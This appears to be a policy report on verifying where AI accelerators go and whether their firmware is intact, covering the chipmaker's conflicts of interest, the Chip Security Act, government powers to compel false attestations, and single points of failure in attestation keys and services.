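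The public learned of the June 2025 sales ban only in November 2026, when the two US departments published it. NVIDIA may have told investigators much earlier, but a regulator in another state that relied on NVIDIA's public statements would have gone 17 months without a warning. Huang testified that he learned of the ban some time after the company's general counsel imposed it, and that he couldn't recall when.

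Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that Huang also told the senators he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. A person familiar with the Justice Department's investigations told WKYU that NVIDIA was cooperating and was not a target. The case shows that a regulator can infer little from a seller's sincere belief, because a company that checks less will also have fewer reasons for suspicion. It does not establish that NVIDIA knowingly ignored diversion.

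### The case for relying on the chipmaker

NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted sales to the company. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars a company from buying sensitive US technology without a license, on November 23, 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had favored the listing for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce. If a rule had forbidden chipmakers to act on their own suspicions, Megaspeed could have kept buying from NVIDIA during those 17 months.

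Regulators also lack staff. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, that the US Senate had found BIS very short of resources and dependent on chipmakers to comply voluntarily. A new authority in A would probably begin with even fewer people. NVIDIA already has the sales records, the engineers and a commercial relationship with many operators. Its engineers are also the most likely to recognize when a strange measurement comes from a memory repair rather than tampering.

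The chipmaker also has strong reasons to take compliance seriously. Breaking export controls can lead to prosecution, and the Megaspeed affair has led to subpoenas of NVIDIA, congressional hearings and support for laws the company had opposed. But the sales ban came a month after investigators asked for records, and NVIDIA announced its neocloud mandate the day before Huang's first congressional interview. This timing doesn't prove cause, but it fits the simple model above, since the chipmaker acted when the chance of exposure was high. The regulator in A can't count on the same effect, because it may have no power to demand records from a company in C.

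### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make part of this voluntary work mandatory under US law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with feasible techniques.

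The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and Commerce would choose which to require. The options include periodic inspections of the buyer's site, statements by companies about where their chips are, and signals that let a server check a chip's location. Some of these depend on the seller's word much more than others. Others can recheck a signed and timed answer from a GPU, whereas a company statement, even as a legal document, is subject to largely the same conflict of interest. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic". Inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows the date can move equipment beforehand.

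Manufacturers would also have to tell the government about credible information that a chip has reached a forbidden user, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That requirement addresses the delay in reporting, but the company would still judge first whether its information is credible.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his interview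 with MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA neither confirmed his account nor responded to requests for comment.

The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a trade group speaks for many companies, and a feature NVIDIA could provide might be hard for a smaller maker. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason for caution, since customers abroad, especially in China, may distrust a chip that reports its location. Still, in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, a former congressional staff member described NVIDIA as the bill's biggest opponent, and NVIDIA declined to comment. By December 2026, Huang was telling senators that NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling.

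Outside estimates also make cost a weak objection. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that tracking would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found location signals to be the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. A regulator that asks a chipmaker whether a check is feasible should get the answer in writing from engineers and have someone outside the industry test it.

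As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, people familiar with the talks told the journalist Maggie Eastland. Congress has not released the bill's final text, and both chambers still have to pass it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so enactment looks likely, although the White House can still lobby for changes.

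### Pollution auditors and aircraft certifiers

Researchers have studied in other industries what happens when a judge of compliance depends on the company it judges. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay outside firms to audit their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which followed 473 plants for two years. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

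Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, apparently because a bad report had become more likely.

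The trial introduced most of the changes together, so its main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Some also don't suit AI accelerators. A regulator can assign an outside verifier at random, but only NVIDIA can endorse an NVIDIA GPU. Paying the chipmaker a fixed fee for attestations wouldn't change its much larger income from sales. Repeat measurements are easier to transfer because they work whatever the source of the bias.

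The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers a closer parallel in one respect, because it delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Boeing paid employees known as authorized representatives to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. This gave a small agency access to people who understood the aircraft. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this arrangement before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

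*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes several cases in which representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gives the FAA the power to approve individual representatives and forbids supervisors to interfere with their work.

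This is weaker evidence than the trial, since there is no comparison group of similar aircraft that Boeing's employees didn't help certify. The survey also can't show that pressure caused the crashes, but it suggests that a separate job title isn't enough protection. A chipmaker's staff would face similar pressure if they had to fail the company's largest customers.

### Which remedy reaches which decision

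| Decision | How the seller's interest could act | Most useful remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which devices the check covers | It leaves out an older generation or a valued group of customers | The regulator defines coverage and compares the devices with sales records | GPUs that changed hands without a record |
| What counts as a pass | It drops a check or accepts a long network delay | The regulator sets the policy and keeps raw evidence | False endorsements and reference values |
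| How to class an anomaly | It records a missing GPU as a spare | Fixed categories with time limits, and random re-checks | Convincing dummy hardware |
| When to tell the regulator | It investigates privately while sales continue | A legal deadline and automatic copies of failed results | Suspicions that nobody writes down |

Policy set by the regulator is the most effective safeguard, because it removes the chipmaker's discretion before the chipmaker knows which customer the policy will affect. The policy should specify which GPUs must attest, the longest acceptable delay, how long a GPU may remain in storage without an inspection, and how many hours the chipmaker has to report a failure. The chipmaker's engineers should help draft it, since a regulator working alone could easily write a rule that every repaired GPU would violate.

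Raw evidence is most useful when the regulator receives it at the same time as the chipmaker. An archive that the chipmaker keeps and releases on request offers less protection, because the chipmaker could choose what to save.

Random re-checks are likely to catch a chipmaker that is often lenient, but they will probably miss a rare favor. If the regulator re-checks 300 of the 10,000 accelerators and the chipmaker has wrongly passed 100, the regulator has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the chipmaker has wrongly passed only two, the chance is about 6%. The re-check also has to test the disputed fact. For example, appraising the same evidence again won't expose an empty server shell, because someone has to open the server.

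Separate reporting lines help mainly with anomalies and delays, where an employee's judgment matters. NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). That is an improvement if it settles who is responsible. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. But a board also answers to shareholders who profit from sales. A compliance officer would be more independent if they could send findings to the regulator without anyone's permission and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

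Penalties for false results raise F in the calculation above, but they have little effect while p remains near zero, so a regulator should fund re-checks before it argues about the size of the fine. The penalty should also distinguish a false result from an honest error that the chipmaker reports promptly, or the company will have a reason to hide its mistakes. The regulator in A may find it hard to collect a fine from a company in C. It could put the penalty in a contract or stop accepting that company's attestations, though rejecting the attestations would also punish operators who had bought the chips in good faith.

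## What governments can demand of a chipmaker at home

A chipmaker that wants to report honestly may still receive an order from its own government. C's aim in giving such an order would depend on how the three states in the example get along. If C is an ally of B, it may want the operator's altered chips to pass. If C and B are rivals, C may want honest chips to fail, or to receive no verdict, so that A punishes the operator. C may also want to know which sites A is checking.

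A and C can be the same state, as when the US Commerce Department enforces export rules with the help of NVIDIA's tools. The chipmaker's government then poses a considerable risk to the operator in B but little to the regulator.

### What a state could ask for

**False certificates.** C could have the chipmaker certify keys that someone holds outside any genuine chip. The holder could then produce evidence for accelerators that don't exist, or in place of ones that the operator has moved or altered. Software wouldn't catch the fraud, because every signature would be valid. An inspector might catch it by trying to match each certified identity to a chip in a rack. A regulator with production records could also find that there are more certificates than chips. The operator would protest if the false certificates made it appear to own undeclared chips, but not if they helped it cheat.

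The chipmaker could sign firmware that reports debugging access as closed when it is open. The operator's engineers are well placed to notice because they have the chip and can test it. Outside researchers could spot a version made for one site by comparing the firmware that different customers receive. If every customer received the same version, somebody would have to study the code instead.

Even a careful review can miss a deliberate flaw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is a report on chips that could prove compliance with international rules. It mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Part of the suspicion about DES turned out to be wrong, since its designers had strengthened it against an attack that outsiders didn't yet know. The evidence that Dual_EC_DRBG had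 been weakened was much stronger, and the US standards agency withdrew it in 2014. Aarne and Petrie expect flaws in a chip's physical defenses to be harder to spot than flaws in cryptography.

**False reference values.** The chip could accurately report the hash of altered firmware while the chipmaker's manifest lists that hash as correct. A regulator that keeps dated copies of the manifests would see a new hash appear under an old version number. It could also compare copies with regulators elsewhere to find out whether the chipmaker had given it a different manifest. Neither check would catch altered firmware that the chipmaker released to everyone as a routine update.

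**Revocation or refusal of service.** C could cut off a rival's chips without asking anyone to lie. The regulator and the operator would notice at once, but they might not learn the cause. The issuer chooses any reason given in a revocation notice, and a refusal can look like an outage. If the same request works for customers in other countries, the regulator has some evidence of selective treatment.

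C could tell the verifier to pass or fail particular chips regardless of their evidence. This is the easiest lie to expose, provided the regulator has the raw evidence and its own software to appraise it.

Probably nobody outside the chipmaker would notice the evidence being copied. C could use the IP addresses, device identities and certificates that NVIDIA collects through NRAS to see who is checking which chips and when. A regulator that worries about copying can't rely on detecting it, and should avoid sending the evidence to the chipmaker at all.

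### US surveillance and export powers

US surveillance law is much better suited to copying evidence than to fabricating it. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can intercept the messages of foreigners outside the country without a warrant. The government can direct an "electronic communication service provider" to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". In 2024 Congress extended the definition of such a provider to include other service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications.

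A request from A's regulator to NRAS is plausibly a communication, and NVIDIA has access to the service that receives it, so an order for copies seems possible. Lawyers could dispute whether an attestation service fits the definition. It would be hard to argue that a false certificate counts as assistance with an "acquisition".

A company that receives such a directive must keep it secret. It can challenge the directive in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in private, and can publish only rough counts of the orders it receives. Even the court's interpretation of the law can stay secret. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that two senators complained in October 2026 about a March opinion that the government should have released by September 13.

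Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because the court had authorized it until March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wants Congress to renew the law soon so that internet companies don't refuse to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* His concern suggests that companies have some room to resist when the legal basis for a demand is uncertain.

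The nearest US precedent for compelled firmware is the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. A federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get past an iPhone's passcode protections, which would have required Apple to write and sign new software. The court relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple fought the order publicly and argued, among other things, that the order compelled it to speak. The FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone. A magistrate in New York refused a similar request, and no higher court settled the question.

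Export control gives selective denial a firmer basis. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule of November 16 that covers data centers worldwide. The rule requires a license if a party knows that covered chips will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other places, access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or less than 8% of a 10,000-H100 site.

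The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data center in B later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, it needs US authorization. BIS can also impose a license requirement by informing a party that particular items pose an unacceptable risk. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department says it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

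None of this requires NVIDIA to revoke a certificate. But US export rules also forbid anyone to service an item they know is involved in a violation. It is unclear whether answering an attestation request counts as servicing the chip, so a cautious company might well refuse to answer. Refusing could be lawful, and NVIDIA could usually explain why it refused, because export restrictions don't normally come with a duty of secrecy. For example, NVIDIA disclosed the April 2025 restriction on its H20 chip, along with expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. But a letter about one customer's 10,000 chips might be too minor for NVIDIA to report to investors.

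The Chip Security Act could also make some of the copying routine. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version for the defense bill in June, though the final text may differ. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and require designers and sellers to supply the data. The department could also require different security mechanisms for different regions and parties. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

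The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock tied to location) or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. But it doesn't forbid the department from requiring them, and the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

A government can also influence a company without using a statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump lobbied NVIDIA's board directly before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026. The lobbying did not concern attestation, but a regulator that considers only statutes will underestimate what C can ask for.

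### The same demands under Chinese law

Suppose instead that the 10,000 accelerators are Huawei's and C is China. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help.

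These articles clearly apply to a Chinese chipmaker, but they don't mention signing keys or altered products. The law firm Zhong Lun argued on Huawei's behalf in 2018 that Chinese law does not authorize the government to make equipment makers install backdoors. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that legal limits matter little where courts cannot hold the government to them. Clarke's objection seems stronger for a foreign regulator, which would have no practical way to enforce those limits.

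China's cybersecurity rules are more specific. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and a chipmaker that runs an online verifier would probably count as a network operator. Rules from 2021 require product makers to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They also restrict sharing unpublished details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. So if Huawei found a flaw in its attestation firmware, the Chinese government would learn about it early, while the regulator in A might have to wait for publication.

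China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Huawei's verifier stored its records in China and A's regulator counted as such a body, Beijing could also keep that raw evidence from the regulator without asking Huawei to make a false statement.

The Chinese duties are broader and vaguer than the US ones, and a company has less chance of contesting them in court. But the regulator in A can see neither a secret US directive to NVIDIA nor a secret Chinese request to Huawei.

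### The UK's notices and the order to Apple

A state can also make demands of a chipmaker based abroad. Section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator", and the government can serve it on companies abroad. The recipient may not reveal the notice without permission.

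The Act defines telecommunications operators broadly enough that an online attestation service with UK customers may count as one. It explicitly includes a power to remove encryption, but a power to make a company certify a false identity is much harder to find in the text.

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the UK had given Apple a notice the month before demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside the UK. Apple had no key to backups that used its strongest setting. It could not legally confirm the notice, but it publicly withdrew that setting from UK users. In April a tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the bare details of Apple's challenge secret. US officials said in August that the UK had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that the UK had issued a new notice limited to British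 users.

Apple responded without publicly defying the government or secretly weakening its product. A chipmaker could similarly stop signing results for A's regulator when it can no longer do so honestly, and the regulator could require this in its contract. The contract couldn't override the law in C, but even an unexplained withdrawal would warn the regulator. The chipmaker's withdrawal alone should not put the operator in B in breach.

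The table gives one reading of how far these laws go.

| Demand | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate, reference value or verdict | No express power | General duty to assist, with disputed limits | Not an obvious use of a notice |
| Firmware that misreports | Unsettled since the 2016 iPhone dispute | General duty to assist, with disputed limits | A notice can remove protection, but misreporting goes further |
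| Revocation or refusal of service | Strong basis for refusal in export controls, weaker for revocation | The 2020 Export Control Law could support refusal | Sanctions law is a likelier basis than a notice |
| Copies of evidence | Section 702, if the service fits the definition | Strong basis for data held in China | A notice and a warrant, if the chipmaker counts as an operator |

### China's suspicion of the H20

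The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA on July 31, 2025, to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and asked NVIDIA for supporting documents.

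The statement included no technical evidence of a backdoor. It cited an American proposal and an American assessment of what was feasible as reasons to suspect the H20, which was already on sale. These are weak evidence about the H20 itself, but they are a reasonable basis for asking questions.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied the suspicion, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial may well be true, but it concerns what is in the chip, while most of the demands described above would involve NVIDIA's keys and online services. Revoking a certificate leaves the chip running but can put its owner in breach of a rule.

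In December 2025, as NVIDIA prepared to introduce Fleet Intelligence, TRT World reported that the Chinese regulator had questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Security specialists said that developers could build such features without compromising the chip. Fleet Intelligence was optional then, but NVIDIA has since decided to require it of neoclouds outside the United States. It is not a backdoor, because customers know about it and can read the agent's source code. But Beijing was right to expect that proposals for tracking would be put into practice.

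China has since restricted NVIDIA's chips further. In January 2026 it limited purchases of the newer H200 to special circumstances such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). By May it was blocking both the H20 and the H200 even though Washington had approved sales, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which cites the Financial Times. Observers have suggested several motives, including security, bargaining with Washington and support for Chinese chipmakers, so the restrictions are weak evidence that Beijing found anything wrong with the chips.

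### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of intelligence services controlling a security vendor is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970, as The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported in 2020. The agencies had the company sell weakened machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

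Most employees did not know who owned the company. In 1977 one of its engineers fixed the weakness in Syria's machines, and the company fired him after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's traffic. So skilled staff can notice sabotage and still fail to warn the customer.

The Crypto AG case shows that a vendor's location is a poor guide to who controls it. Customers trusted Swiss neutrality without knowing that two other states owned the company. A regulator should ask who owns an endorser as well as where it is based. Unlike Crypto AG's ownership, the US government's stake of about 10% in Intel, which it agreed to take in August 2025, is public, and it came without a board seat. The Crypto AG case doesn't show that a state has compelled a false attestation, because the owners wanted to read messages, not to falsify compliance reports.

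### Would losing the foreign market deter a state?

A chipmaker caught lying for its government could lose its foreign customers, and the government would bear part of that cost, which is a serious reason to expect restraint. NVIDIA sold about $17 billion of products in China in fiscal 2025, so a 10% chance of losing that market would have meant an expected loss of $1.7 billion in sales a year. The US government also had a direct stake in later sales, because it approved H200 exports on condition that it received a 25% cut.

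The threat works only while the market is open. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, according to Antena 3. As American chipmakers sell less in China, Washington has less to lose there from a false attestation. Sales to Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia are now the more important restraint.

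Customers also need another supplier before they can leave. An analyst cited by BGR estimated that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on NVIDIA hardware. Buyers in that position may protest but keep buying. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying but soon resumed buying the company's machines, according to the CIA history that the Post drew on. The Soviet Union and China avoided this problem by never buying from Crypto AG.

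Retaliation by B's government could be a deterrent, but it may be slow. After the US rule of November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures while extending its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* attributes this patience partly to Xi Jinping's wish for stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Since even an open restriction can draw a delayed response, a government may not retaliate at all over a suspicious outage at a verifier.

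The same reasoning applies to Chinese chips. A chipmaker that sells mainly at home has little foreign revenue to protect, while one trying to win customers abroad has to worry about its reputation. In either country the government makes the decision and the company bears most of the commercial loss, so the government may go ahead even if the chipmaker is reluctant.

The threat of lost sales should deter routine lying best, since each false result adds another chance of exposure. It deters a single false pass in a military crisis much less, because C may then care more about hiding B's site than about a decade of chip sales. It hardly deters an open refusal of service, because foreign buyers already know that export controls exist. The regulator in A should therefore judge the risk site by site. The chipmaker's reputation may be enough protection if C has little interest in the outcome, but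 if the site could affect the military balance between C and its rivals, the regulator needs evidence that nobody in C can alter or withhold.

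## Dependence on one company's keys and online services

The regulator in A can lose its evidence even if nobody in C wants to interfere. A server can fail, a thief can copy a key, or the chipmaker can close an old service. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone can stop or mislead the whole system. The regulator can look for such parts in the system's design before it relies on any chip.

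### Removing one part at a time

1. Draw everything between the GPU and the regulator's decision, including the keys, the online services, the software and the organizations that run them.
2. Suppose one part stops working, and write down what the regulator would see.
3. Suppose instead that someone hostile controls or has copied that part, and write down the result again.
4. Label each result as a false pass (a GPU that breaks the rule passes), a false alarm (an honest GPU fails) or silence (no usable result).
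5. Restore the part and go on to the next.

Steps 2 and 3 can lead to very different outcomes. If NVIDIA lost a plant's issuing key in a fire, GPUs already certified with it would still pass, but if a thief copied the key, imitation GPUs could pass too. The table shows the results for a regulator that accepts tokens from NRAS.

| Part | If it stops working | If someone hostile controls or copies it |
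|---|---|---|
| One GPU's identity key | Silence from that GPU | False passes under that GPU's identity |
| A plant's issuing key | No change for existing GPUs | False passes from imitation GPUs, then false alarms if NVIDIA revokes the key's certificate |
| Root key | No change for existing GPUs | The same false passes, with no higher key to revoke it |
| RIM service and manifest-signing keys | Silence for firmware without a stored manifest | False passes for altered firmware |
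| OCSP service | Silence, or false passes if the verifier ignores missing answers | Revoked GPUs pass or honest GPUs fail |
| NRAS and its token-signing key | Silence | False passes and false alarms |
| NVIDIA as a company | Silence, once stored revocation answers expire | All three |

A diagram of these dependencies should include the outside cloud providers and user accounts that attestation diagrams usually omit. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error code for when the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) fails to download a "Nitro Attestation Document". Nitro is Amazon's technology for isolating work in its cloud, so NRAS apparently depends on Amazon as well. NVIDIA also announced that from August 15, 2025, all three of its attestation services would require an API key, which is a password for software. Users create these keys through an NVIDIA GPU Cloud account,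 so a regulator that lost its account could lose access to all three services.

Keys can also depend on each other in unexpected ways. In the example response that NVIDIA publishes for its OCSP service, an issuing key for H100 reference values also certifies the server that answers revocation queries about them. If NVIDIA lost that key, it couldn't renew the server's certificate with it, and the answers could stop when the certificate expired.

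### When a service stops answering

Intel warns that if the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel recommends that client software retry. Intel's service can also use a local verifier for the GPU evidence, which avoids the call to NRAS but still needs manifests and revocation information from NVIDIA.

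There is little public information about how often NRAS fails. NVIDIA (2025) lists NRAS, RIM and OCSP separately on its status page. Pingoru's *Is NVIDIA NGC down?* (2026), which tracks this page, counted 15 incidents on the wider cloud platform in the 12 months to November 2026 and attributed none to attestation. But it follows only eight components and doesn't say whether the attestation services are among them, so this isn't good evidence that they had no outages. A regulator should therefore keep its own log of outages.

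If each of the three services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, a check that needs all three can succeed 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.7% of the time. That means about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 hours for one service. Adding Intel's service as an equally reliable fourth raises the total to about 35 hours. The 99.9% figure is illustrative, and NVIDIA has not promised it.

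Services often share equipment, so the assumption that they fail independently is doubtful. RIPE NCC's *RPKI CA and Publication as a Service unavailable* describes an outage of about 49 minutes at the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe. A fault in shared storage stopped both its certificate authority and a separate publication service, and engineers could not reach the publication service's backup. If NVIDIA's three services always failed together, the yearly downtime would be 9 hours instead of 26, but none could substitute for another.

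The length of each outage also matters. An operator that has to attest weekly can easily work around 26 one-hour outages by trying again the same day, but a single 26-hour outage could make all 10,000 GPUs miss a one-day deadline.

The fault may also be on the operator's server. Phala Network (2025), which runs protected virtual machines, reported that an Intel component on one of its servers stopped in August 2025, and no protected machine on that server could attest. The component had sent malformed requests for certificate data, but the error message suggested that the data was missing. A regulator that relied on the message might have blamed Intel's certificate service.

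Updates can also interrupt verification. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025), a change to the OCSP service on August 5, 2025, was incompatible with older client software. A regulator that had tested and frozen its software the month before would have had to update it.

### Intel's closure of its attestation service

On April 2, 2025, Intel closed an attestation service that verified evidence from SGX, its technology for protected environments on processors. The closure covered every version of the programming interface. Intel had restricted the development version on September 29, 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*.

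Intel told users to move to one of two replacements. With Intel Trust Authority, they would still rely on Intel for verdicts, while Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP) is open-source software that customers can use to build an attestation service on their own premises. Intel said that many processors using the old service were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with DCAP. Its newer server processors had already dropped the old method by 2022 because, according to Intel (2022), customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. The change therefore gave DCAP users some independence from Intel, but they had to do the work of moving.

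Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data inside Intel's protected environments, had to upgrade its whole network to DCAP. It later announced, in *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, a ban on machines with certain end-of-life Intel processors and told their owners to provide newer ones. The operator in B could face a similar demand to replace 10,000 working accelerators.

DCAP users still depend on Intel for certificates. In late 2022 Intel announced that it would close two old versions of the interface to its certification service. Scott_R_Intel, an Intel forum moderator, gave the deadline as October 31, 2025 in *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, and Intel later extended it by six months. Users of the old versions had more than three years to switch.

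Intel's routine renewals can be harder to plan for. Jun Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace a signing certificate before it expired on May 21, 2025. A moderator answered that Intel had issued a new one that day. Intel may have already planned the renewal, but a treaty body should not have to learn about it from a forum.

### A flaw in key generation

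In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw in software that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The chips had passed official security certification, but the software generated keys from prime numbers that followed a hidden pattern. With enough computing power, someone could work out the private key from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that breaking a key of the length used on Estonia's identity cards would cost up to about $40,000 in rented computing.

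The flaw affected about 760,000 Estonian cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and log in to public services. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but Estonia's authorities learned of it only at the end of August, when the researchers told them. On November 3 the government suspended the affected certificates. The cards could also generate a different type of key without the flaw, so cardholders could replace their keys remotely or at an office.

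NVIDIA's published OCSP example uses elliptic-curve keys, so the Infineon flaw doesn't apply to it. But a comparable flaw in an accelerator's key generator would let an operator impersonate two GPUs for about $80,000 at the Estonian price. It would also make every GPU with a key from that generator suspect at once.

The researchers could recognize a weak key from the public key alone, so a regulator that had already recorded the public key of each of its 10,000 GPUs could quickly identify those with a flaw of this kind.

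### Why a chip is harder to repair

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors already in use, so a regulator should plan for this kind of loss.

Estonia could recover because its cards could generate new keys and the state could certify them. A GPU's identity key is permanent, and its certificate is permanent in practice. If any certificate in a GPU's chain is revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement.

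Chips can recover from some firmware flaws. Intel's Trusted Compute Base Recovery procedure, for example, lets an updated processor prove that it has received a security fix. This helps when the fix protects the secrets beneath the firmware. If an attacker has already obtained a secret set during manufacture, a firmware update doesn't undo that.

NVIDIA faces a harder choice if an issuing key is stolen. Suppose the stolen key certified 6,000 of the operator's 10,000 GPUs. If NVIDIA leaves the key's certificate valid, the thief can keep certifying imitations. If NVIDIA revokes it, all 6,000 genuine GPUs fail attestation, even though the operator did nothing wrong. Replacing them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $180 million.

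The regulator could accept only certificates issued before the theft, much as browser makers have done with some certificate authorities. But the thief can backdate new certificates, so the regulator needs an independent record of which ones existed before the theft.

### When the company fails, is sold or moves on

NVIDIA is unlikely to go bankrupt soon, but a regulator may also have to deal with smaller chipmakers. After a bankruptcy, the regulator could still use saved root certificates and manifests to check a chip's signature and firmware. But it could not get new revocation answers, and nobody could sign a firmware fix that the chip would accept. Creditors might also try to sell the signing keys, and a buyer could use them to certify imitations.

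The sale of a chipmaker can put its keys under another country's law. In 2024, for example, SoftBank of Japan bought the British AI chipmaker Graphcore. A regulator that had accepted a chipmaker because of its home country would have to reassess it after such a sale.

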